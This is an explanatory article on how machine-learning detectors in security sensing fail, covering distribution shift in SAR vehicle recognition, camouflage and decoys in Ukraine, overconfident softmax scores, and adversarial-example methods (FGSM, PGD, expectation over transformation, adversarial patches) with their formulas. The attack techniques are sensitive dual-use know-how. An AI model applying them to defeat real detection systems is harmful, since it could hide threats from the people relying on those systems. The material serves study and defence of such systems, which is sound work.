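# How machine-learning detectors fail against unusual and deceptive inputs in security sensing

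## From a physical scene to an alarm

In security sensing, a detector is a system that decides from sensor data whether an object or event of interest is present, such as a drone near a runway, a knife at a school entrance or a missile in flight. Many detectors now contain a classifier, a component that has learned from examples to assign a score to each possible label ("drone", "bird", "airliner"). A detector can fail to report something that is present (a missed detection) or raise an alarm when it is absent (a false alarm). Both errors become more likely when the input differs from what the builders planned for, and an opponent can create such inputs on purpose. In June 2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks painted in vivid black-and-white stripes. Experts in *Zebra Trucks*, a report by the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), describe the stripes as an attempt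 to confuse the image recognition of Ukrainian drones. People recognise the trucks easily, so the paint makes sense only as a measure against software.

### The chain

Suppose a small drone flies towards a stadium at dusk. The scene also contains some gulls, the floodlight masts and a distant airliner. A radar on the roof sends out pulses and records the echoes. Signal processing removes noise and the echoes of stationary objects, then groups the remaining echoes into candidates, each with a position, a speed and an echo strength. The classifier scores every candidate. Tracking software joins the candidates from successive sweeps into a path and, if the site has several sensors, sensor fusion combines their readings or their decisions. If the score for "drone" passes a chosen value, the threshold, the system raises an alarm. An operator then looks at the screen, and perhaps a camera picture,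 and decides what to do.

Some systems classify an object before tracking it, but the US Department of Homeland Security's *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a briefing for public-safety agencies that buy drone detectors, puts tracking first. The briefing also reports results from the department's own test flights, in which systems failed at different stages. One short-range radar located the drone at least once in 65 percent of flights, but its machine-learning model identified the aircraft correctly in only 20 of 132 cases, or 15 percent (the slide prints 11). A second radar detected a drone on 67 of 112 occasions and classified 66 of those. The camera paired with it made 57 detections and classified all of them. The classifier seems to have been the weak part of the first system, whereas nearly all of the second system's failures were missed detections.

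Errors can also arise when one component passes information to another. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, though nobody had tried to fool the car. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reviews the official investigation. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times, and each change erased the record of where she had been. Without that record the software could not predict that her path would cross the car's. Uber later altered the software to keep earlier positions when a label changed, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

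The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airports in *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019) that they will probably need dedicated, specially trained staff to distinguish false alarms from drones. It adds that detection systems cannot determine intent or the level of threat. The operator can therefore conclude from an alarm only that something resembles a drone, and needs other information to judge whether it is dangerous.

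### What the sensors measure

A camera measures visible light, recording for each pixel how much red, green and blue arrives from one direction. A single picture therefore shows colour, pattern and outline, but does not directly measure distance or temperature. Detail depends on how many pixels fall on the object, so the FAA prefers pixels per foot of scene to a camera's megapixel count as a guide to usefulness.

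A thermal infrared sensor measures the radiation that objects give off because they are warm. It works without daylight, and its image depends on temperature and surface material. A hot engine stands out, while a painted pattern may barely show. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) calls the stripes on Russian trucks useless against thermal sensors, but a comment in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, allows that the paint itself may lower the heat signature.

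A radar sends out radio pulses and measures their echoes. NASA's *HORUS Final Paper* describes how the delay of an echo gives an object's distance and the change in frequency gives its speed. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light c, so a delay t means a distance of c × t / 2. An echo that returns after 20 microseconds comes from 3 kilometres away. An object moving towards the radar at speed v shifts a signal of frequency f by 2 × v × f / c, which is 1,000 hertz for a 10-gigahertz radar and a drone approaching at 15 metres per second. Motion across the line of sight produces no such shift, and neither does hovering, which helps explain why the FAA lists hovering drones among the hard cases for radar. Spinning propellers add small shifts of their own, which some classifiers use to tell drones from birds.

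The most common imaging radar is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which moves as it collects echoes and combines them into a detailed image of the ground. Brighter areas of the image returned a stronger signal. Vehicles and buildings tend to appear bright because smooth surfaces and right angles reflect the pulse back to the radar. SAR works at night, but its images are full of artefacts and only trained analysts read them well. Zhang and colleagues remark that this makes it tempting to use a classifier instead.

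### How a classifier arrives at a score

A detector learns what a truck looks like from examples rather than from written rules. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that developers feed the algorithm a very large number of labelled images, and that it learns which colours, patterns and textures go with which label. In a neural network, the most common type of image classifier, training starts from arbitrary internal numbers called weights. The network computes scores for a training image, a formula measures how far those scores are from the correct label, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. The weights come to encode whatever separated the labels in those images, which may be the shape of a truck, forest-green paint, or the "Z" that Russian vehicles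 carry.

The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs that the examples represent. It is narrow partly by design. De Cubber points out that an algorithm trained on military buses should not also detect school buses, so a developer cannot simply aim for a classifier that recognises vehicles regardless of their paint.

The output is one raw number per label, which most networks then convert into shares that add up to 1. They raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divide each result by the sum of the results. Raw numbers of 3 for "drone", 1 for "bird" and 0 for "airliner" become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The 0.84 can be read as a probability only if someone has checked it against outcomes, and then only for inputs like those in the check. The shares also add up to 1 when none of the labels fits the object in front of the sensor. When Zhang and colleagues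 ran three recognition models on drone footage of a Jeep, none had a label for Jeeps, and one often called it a building.

### Moving the threshold

The scores of drones and birds overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. According to the department's briefing, a drone detector may report every object in view, including birds and commercial planes, or only the objects it classifies as drones, depending on its setting.

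An invented example can quantify the trade-off. A detector processes 1,000 readings of birds and 1,000 of drones. The raw scores for birds follow a bell curve centered on 0, and those for drones follow one centered on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Missed detections per 1,000 drones | False alarms per 1,000 birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 309 |
| 1 | 159 | 159 |
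| 1.5 | 309 | 67 |
| 2 | 500 | 23 |

Each row is one point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of real targets detected against the share of harmless objects that trigger an alarm, for every possible threshold. A detector that guessed at random would trace the diagonal. Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve, and improving both columns at once requires a better classifier or sensor. If the drones' average score were 3 instead of 2, a threshold of 1 would still give 159 false alarms, but misses would fall from 159 to 23.

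The curve holds only for the kind of inputs used to produce it. Suppose an opponent changes the drones' appearance so that their average score drops from 2 to 1. With the threshold still at 1, the detector now misses 500 of every 1,000 drones instead of 159, and the operator's screen does not show the change because a missed drone triggers no alarm. The operator can return to 159 misses only by lowering the threshold to 0, where half of all birds set off the alarm.

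The US Federal Trade Commission described a similar case at a school in its complaint against Evolv Technologies, whose AI-based scanners look for weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing. It said that after school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent, double the earlier rate according to Gizmodo's report on the filing. The FTC's announcement does not define that rate. It could mean that half of harmless visitors set off an alarm or that half of all alarms were false, and these are very different burdens. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it told customers that some knives would still get through, that false alarms would rise and that they might need more staff.

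### Unusual, disguised and computed inputs

Some difficult inputs are unusual but not deliberate. When snow covers a vehicle or a new model of drone comes on the market, the readings no longer resemble the training examples. This difference between the inputs a detector receives in use and its training distribution is called distribution shift. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of attacks and defences, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) treat research on natural shifts as a related but distinct field because it assumes no adversary.

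A disguised input shows an object whose appearance someone has changed by craft and guesswork. In 2023 images emerged of Russian aircraft with tyres laid on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane disguised this way. Such a disguise works by making the object unusual. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. The laboratory calls the underlying weakness brittleness, a sharp loss of accuracy when inputs differ modestly from those a system was built or tested on.

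An attacker creates a computed input, or adversarial example, by optimisation, using the target model or a stand-in to calculate which changes to the input will push the score furthest in the wrong direction. Tekeste and colleagues define "adversarial example" more loosely, as any input altered within given constraints to deceive a model, which would include striped paint. The stricter sense is more useful for judging evidence. A large and varied test collection gives a fair estimate of how often unusual inputs cause errors, but not of how often computed ones do, because the attacker searches for exactly the cases that the collection lacks.

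### Deceiving the sensor and deceiving the classifier

These inputs can cause errors at two points in the chain, the sensor and the learned classifier. Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal, which it records as real. Zhang and colleagues note that a transmitter answering a SAR's pulses can insert false information anywhere in the image. Because the false information is then in the data, an experienced analyst looking at the image is no better placed than software to detect it. By contrast, a well-known 3D-printed turtle had a computed surface pattern that led an image classifier to label it a rifle. The camera recorded the turtle correctly, and anyone looking at the photograph would have recognized it, so the error arose only in the learned step from picture to label.

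The two failures need different fixes. More training examples, or a person who checks the image, can correct a classifier that misreads good data. Neither can recover information missing from a spoofed reading. The defender needs a sensor that can reject the false signal, or a second sensor of a different type. A spoofed reading is therefore little evidence about machine learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that an opponent who can write false objects into a SAR image has no reason to settle for noise that fools only the software.

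Decoys, objects made to be mistaken for real targets, fall between sensor deception and classifier deception. The sensor measures a decoy accurately, but if the decoy is good enough, nothing in that sensor's reading distinguishes it from a real target, and the consequences are the same as if the sensor had been deceived. A crude decoy that a person would spot in the same picture exploits only the classifier.

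### Hiding and faking

An opponent may try to hide a real threat, causing a missed detection, or to fake one, causing a false alarm. Russian forces appear to have tried both, by putting tyres on aircraft wings and, according to RFE/RL, by painting outlines of aircraft and submarines on their bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. Fakes can also wear defenders down. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues constructed, people review every positive detection, and enough decoys would take up so much of their time that they had to ignore the system. But each fake that the defenders recognise gives them another training example.

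The RAND team studied only attacks that hide objects, leaving deception for future work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. Its main finding was that hiding attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. This finding does not extend to attacks that fake objects, and part of the reasoning behind it may even suggest the opposite for them. The team calculates that if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99 percent of video frames, a detector working at 30 frames per second would still recognise the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, assuming that errors in different frames are independent. By the same arithmetic, a decoy that fooled the detector in only 1 percent of frames would cause false detections just as often. Requiring several detections in a row before an alarm would remove most of these false detections, but also most of the brief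 detections that reveal a hidden vehicle.

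## Inputs unlike the training data

Calculations of this kind start from an error rate, which developers usually estimate on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. A classifier that gets 99 percent of its test set right will do about as well in use only if the inputs resemble those in the test set. Researchers studying radar images of vehicles have measured how far accuracy can fall when the inputs differ, and have found that part of the high test score may have come from something other than the vehicles.

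### What a test score measures

Let P be a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is a sensor reading and y its correct label. Evaluations usually assume that the pairs in training, testing and use are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn independently from P. Under this assumption, the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly is an unbiased estimate of A, its accuracy in use, with a standard error equal to the square root of A × (1 − A) / n for n test examples. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports 99.1 percent accuracy on 3,203 test images. If the assumption held, the standard error would be 0.17 percentage points, and the true accuracy would very probably lie between 98.8 and 99.4 percent.

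Suppose instead that a share s of the readings in use are of a kind P never produces, while the rest still follow P. For example, some vehicles may be under snow when all the test images date from summer. The accuracy in use can then be anything from (1 − s) × A to (1 − s) × A + s. For A = 0.99 and s = 0.2, the range is 79 to 99 percent, and more test images from the same summer would not narrow it. If every reading is of the new kind, the range is 0 to 100 percent.

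The test set can also fail to be independent of the training set. Shaya points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. If a developer splits a collection at random, near-copies of training images end up in the test set, and the score partly measures how well the detector has memorised its training images.

### Recognising vehicles without the vehicle

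The best-studied example is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of SAR images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. It covers ten vehicle types, including two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The standard test uses training images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test images taken at 15 degrees. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) reports that neural networks' scores on MSTAR rose from 84.66 percent in 2014 to 92.3 percent in 2015 and 99.13 percent in 2016. Later designs have had less than one percentage point left to gain.

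A network learns whatever separates the labels, so it can depend on features that separate them only in one collection of images. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021) describes a photograph classifier that could tell wolves from huskies by the snow or grass around them. In MSTAR the shortcut is clutter, the radar echo of the ground around the vehicle.

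The problem predates today's networks. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that was the same in the training and test images. According to Shaya, they warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions.

One way to measure the shortcut is to train and test a network on the background alone. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network given only clutter scored above 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network still identified the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3 percent of images, averaged over three training runs.

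These experiments show how much the background reveals, but not whether a network trained on whole images uses it. Belloni and colleagues tested that by training a network on whole images and then blacking out parts of the test images. The network was 98 percent accurate on whole images, 27 percent with the vehicle hidden, 33 percent with the clutter hidden and 23 percent with only the clutter visible. From clutter alone, it recognised 97 percent of the trucks, 70 percent of the BTR-70 personnel carriers and 37 percent of the BRDM-2 scout cars, but no more than 9 percent of any other type. They suspect that the network defaulted to "truck" when uncertain, so the truck result may mean little. They attribute the BTR-70 result to matching backgrounds in the training and test images.

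The fall to 33 percent without clutter probably overstates the network's dependence on clutter, since the training set contained nothing like a black surround. When Shaya used the same mask in training and testing, a network given only a central square containing the vehicle scored 98.5 percent. The vehicle is therefore enough for a near-perfect score, but a network trained on whole images may not learn to classify from the vehicle alone.

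Some networks may avoid the shortcut of relying on the background. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports that its MSTAR network classified on target information only. Heiligers and Huizing (2018) also used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image areas that most affect the label, but found that a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten target types. Reliance on the background probably varies with the network's design and training, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*.

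The reasons the ground reveals the vehicle are only partly clear. Peng, Xie and colleagues note that the MSTAR images of one vehicle type often share a single background. Li, Yang and colleagues point to the clutter's texture and to the vehicle's brightness relative to the clutter, which follows similar curves in the training and test images. When they varied the relative brightness at random, the networks relied less on clutter, but large ones still overfitted to it. Belloni and colleagues add that the ground may hold real information about the vehicle, because radar pulses can bounce between the two and leave traces of the vehicle's shape outside its outline. This cannot easily explain Shaya's result, because accuracy fell only from 74.9 to 73.3 percent when he enlarged the blank square from 64 to 96 pixels a side.

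A classifier that depends more on context, such as the background, than on the target can appear robust. Zhang, Qin and colleagues called this "negative robustness" in *SRAW-Attack* (January 2026). In a possible example from Belloni and colleagues, a network still identified the BRDM-2 in 88 percent of images with the vehicle itself blacked out, using the ground and the vehicle's shadow. A tester who altered only the vehicle would see the same label and might conclude that the classifier can recognise a damaged or disguised BRDM-2. They would be partly right, because a shadow carries information about shape. Zhang, Qin and colleagues support their argument with heat maps and earlier studies, but do not measure the effect separately.

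### New ground and new angles

MSTAR cannot be used to test what happens when the background changes, because its vehicles all stand on much the same ground. A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on the other three, a factory, an urban area and woodland. Random guessing among the 40 types would be correct about 2.5 percent of the time.

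| Part of the image used | Accuracy on familiar scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The figures for familiar scenes are probably somewhat high, because the images Shaya held out for this test can include near-duplicates of training images. The drop in accuracy from familiar to new scenes is still very large. In new scenes, accuracy rose by 8 points when he removed the background.

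But background explains only part of the loss. Even the networks trained on the square around the vehicle fell from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. The square measures 80 pixels a side and the median box around a vehicle measures 45, so the box fills about a third of the square and some ground remains. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this ground from the effect of changes in how the vehicles themselves appeared.

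Pretraining on more radar images did not help. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. On ordinary test images it matched the first network, which had been pretrained on photographs, but it was 4 to 6 points better at naming vehicles from the background alone. On new scenes it reached 16.8 percent. The dataset's developers found the opposite ranking of the two networks on new scenes, with both below 20 percent, so the ranking seems to depend on how the networks are trained.

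A change of viewing angle has a similar effect, because it alters a vehicle's shadow and which of its surfaces reflect most strongly. Shaya trained networks on equal numbers of images from different sets of angles and tested them at the angles he had left out. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The standard MSTAR test changes the angle by 2 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though he did not test whether a larger total would.

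In practice a military will have images of some vehicles from many angles and of others from only a few. Shaya simulated this by training the network on images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 types. For the other ten, the nearest training images were 45 degrees away. The network recognised these ten types in 9.0 percent of images, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at the test angle. It assigned 89.5 percent of their images to one of the 30 better-covered types, whereas guessing evenly across all 40 types would have put 75 percent there. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the appearance of the test angle as a cue for those 30 labels. It recognised the better-covered types in 68.6 percent of images, so a user who checked only those would not notice the problem.

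The radar's angle is always known, so Shaya proposes that a system refer an image to an analyst whenever its angle is too far from those of the nearest reference images. He calls the errors confident misidentifications but reports no confidence scores.

### Why high confidence is no safeguard

An operator who ignores labels with low scores will catch such errors only if unfamiliar inputs receive low scores. The usual way of computing scores does not ensure that they do.

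A simple classifier might separate trucks from cars by length alone. Suppose its raw score for "truck" is the length in metres minus 7, divided by 2, and its raw score for "car" is always 0. An 11-metre truck then has raw scores of 2 and 0. The softmax, the standard formula for turning raw scores into shares, gives "truck" e² / (e² + 1), or 88 percent. For a 15-metre truck, the raw score is 4 and the share rises to 98 percent. A 27-metre railway carriage gets a raw score of 10, so the classifier labels it a truck with 99.995 percent confidence, even if the training set contained no railway carriages. Confidence rises with distance from the 7-metre boundary between the two labels, and the formula does not take distance from the training examples into account.

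Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the same thing happens in a large family of neural networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

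If an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, the raw score for label k is α × (v_k · x) + a_k, where the weights v_k and the constant a_k are fixed. The label with the largest v_k · x gains a lead over the others that grows linearly with α, so its softmax share approaches 100 percent. Hein and colleagues showed that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have identical weights in any region.

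The theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, but each pixel has a maximum brightness, which limits how far a real image can be from that data. The theorem therefore does not predict how confident a network will be when it classifies a truck under snow. It does show that confidence need not fall as inputs become less like the training data, so a classifier that is supposed to reject unfamiliar inputs needs an additional mechanism to do so.

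### An Air Force test and Project Maven

In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although its confidence was 90 percent.

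Simpson's figures are round numbers from a talk. The testers also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at the same time, so the test does not show which change reduced the detector's performance. Shaya's experiments make the angle a plausible cause, at least for radar.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that brittleness arises when training data include too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians, but Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to photograph. A military may also have plenty of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images. Shaya cautions that simulated radar images still differ from measured ones, so training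 on them can introduce another distribution shift.

The longest operational record comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to use AI in military work, including the analysis of imagery and video. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The drop resembles the loss of accuracy on new scenes in ATRNet-STAR, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because the cameras, weather and clothing may have changed along with the vegetation.

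The algorithms also struggled in Ukraine with snow, which changes the surroundings and may cover the vehicle, and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In Belloni and colleagues' radar experiments, hiding the turret area caused the most errors for several vehicle types, which suggests that radar classifiers could also struggle with a tank that has lost its turret.

Maven has since spread around the world, and all US military commands now use the Maven Smart System, according to an interview with Manson in The Wire China. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the system distinguishes objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The figures from Afghanistan and the Philippines suggest that any such claim should specify the place and season it applies to. Adapting to new conditions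 is also slow. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and real images of a new kind of damage or terrain become available only after someone has encountered it.

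## Inputs computed to fool a classifier

An attacker can deliberately cause the kinds of errors that snow, jungle and new viewing angles cause by accident. The attacker does this by computing an adversarial example, an input altered to fool the classifier, sometimes by a change too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed this for deep neural networks in 2013, but Tekeste and colleagues trace the weakness to the mid-2000s, when researchers got spam past filters by slightly changing the wording. Those filters were linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence, and the mathematics of the attack is easiest to follow for them.

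### Many small changes to one score

A linear classifier computes its raw score by multiplying each input by a weight, then adding the results and a constant. Suppose the inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 image, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each pixel by 0.02. Changing one pixel moves the score by only 0.0002. But if the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one, the changes add up, and the score falls by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.

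If the attacker chooses each direction at random, most of the changes cancel. The sum of n independent steps of size a, each equally likely to be up or down, has a standard deviation of a × √n, which is 0.0002 × 100 = 0.02 here. The aligned change is 100 times as effective as a typical random one, although both alter every pixel by the same amount.

Whether 2 is a large shift depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and its average differs by 0.02 between pictures of drones and pictures of birds, in the direction of its weight. The scores of drones and birds then have averages 2 apart and standard deviations of 1, like those of the invented detector that missed 159 of every 1,000 drones at a threshold of 1. The aligned change gives the drones the scores of birds, and the detector misses 841. After a random change of the same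 size it still misses about 159. (Neighbouring pixels in a real image are correlated, so the exact figures would differ.)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that an attacker can move the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the maximum change per input, m is the average weight size and n is the number of inputs. They tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the aligned change raised the error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. Each pixel moved by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is a lot, but people can still read such digits easily.

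### From a linear score to a neural network

A neural network does not have one fixed weight per pixel, but calculus supplies a local substitute. Let J(x, y) be the cost, the measure of error that training reduces, for an input x whose correct label is y. The gradient of J with respect to x lists how fast the cost would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. A training program already computes a gradient of the same cost with respect to the weights, and the same procedure gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the cost:

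x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

For a two-label linear classifier this is exactly the aligned change. For a network it is an approximation that works well. With the same quarter-range change, a network that read handwritten digits got 89.4 percent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. A similar network for small colour photographs got 87 percent wrong at a smaller ε. Training on random noise did little to prevent these errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the digit network on images with random noise of the same size, it still got 86 to 90 percent of the computed images wrong.

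FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, although the gradient changes as the image does. Brightening a pixel might raise the cost for the first half of the permitted change and lower it for the second half, in which case a single full step overshoots. Projected gradient descent (PGD), associated with Aleksander Madry and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

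xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection P moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. *Soft Adversarial Training Can Retain Natural Accuracy* (2022) describes PGD as stronger than one-step attacks for this reason. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "bird", lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Developers use the same calculations to train more resistant networks.

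Both methods assume that the attacker can alter the data between the sensor and the classifier. Zhang and colleagues object that an opponent with that much access to a military network could do more destructive things than alter pixels. An attacker without such access has to change the scene itself, and the change has to work from wherever the sensor is.

### Patterns that work from many views

Adversarial examples computed for one image often stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the variation in the calculation. Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of distance, a change of lighting or some camera noise. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered pattern x′ that maximises the average over t of

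log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x))

where d measures the visible difference from the original pattern x, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. The logarithm favours patterns that work fairly well from everywhere. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in half of the views and 0.01 in the rest, and another gives it 0.5 in every view. The average probability is 0.5 for both, but the average logarithm is −2.31 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so the search prefers the second.

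Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with patterns computed to make a classifier label them as a rifle and an espresso, then photographed each object 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. For an attacker who only wants to hide an object, any wrong label is a success, which raises the success rate to 98 percent for the turtle and 90 percent for the baseball. However, these were white-box attacks, computed with full access to the classifier. The team also found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work over a wider range of conditions.

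Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be subtle. Their patch p replaces part of the picture completely, and the search looks for the p that maximises the average of

log P(target label | A(p, x, l, t))

over many images x, locations l and transformations t, where A is the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it into the image. Averaging over images means that the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. In their demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99 percent confidence.

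Brown and colleagues think the patch works because their classifiers give one label per picture and so learn to pick out the most conspicuous object. They expected a system that labels each object separately to report a toaster where the patch was and label the rest of the scene as usual. Many security detectors label objects separately, so the banana result is weak evidence that a patch could hide something from them. Attackers who want to hide something compute the patch against the object-finding step itself, with mixed results outdoors.

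### Competing explanations

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say that researchers still do not agree on the fundamental mechanism behind adversarial examples. The explanations matter in practice because they differ on whether more accurate classifiers, or classifiers an opponent has never seen, would be safer.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity. Popular networks consist largely of linear pieces because these are easy to train, so small changes should add up in them much as they do in a linear score. The success of a single, quickly computed step supports this explanation, as does their finding that errors persist over a wide range of step sizes in the computed direction rather than in isolated pockets. They also found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both got an adversarial example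 wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. When they compared the deep network with a network whose units respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3 percent.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly by tracing which linear pieces a network uses along a line from an image. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the network switched pieces more often in the FGSM direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does refute the idea that one linear piece covers the whole change, but a score can keep rising or falling across many pieces with different slopes, so the basic account of how small changes add up may survive.

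Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the cause to the data. They define a feature f as any number computed from the input, scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. The pixels of the invented drone detector are useful but not robust. For each pixel, y × f(x) averages about 0.01, and a change of 0.02 in the wrong direction lowers that to −0.01. A classifier that ignored such pixels would resist the attack but could not tell drones from birds in that example.

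To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it "cat", and stored it with that label. They then trained a new network only on such pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the new network was right 63.3 percent of the time when the team chose the wrong labels at random. A network trained on the normal set was right 95.3 percent of the time, and guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

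When the wrong labels are random, the network might still learn from faint traces in the alterations of features that people use. In a second version of the experiment, each kind of object always received the same wrong label, so relying on visible features could only lower the network's accuracy. The new network still scored 43.7 percent. It must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds in ordinary photographs, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples are only accidents of one network's weights.

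This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because the team changed the supposed cause in real images and observed the effect. But the explanation does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that make no use of these features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. Among fragile features, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that accompany features people would recognise from patterns that are only artefacts of a data set. The ground texture that classifiers can use to identify vehicles in MSTAR may be an artefact of this kind.

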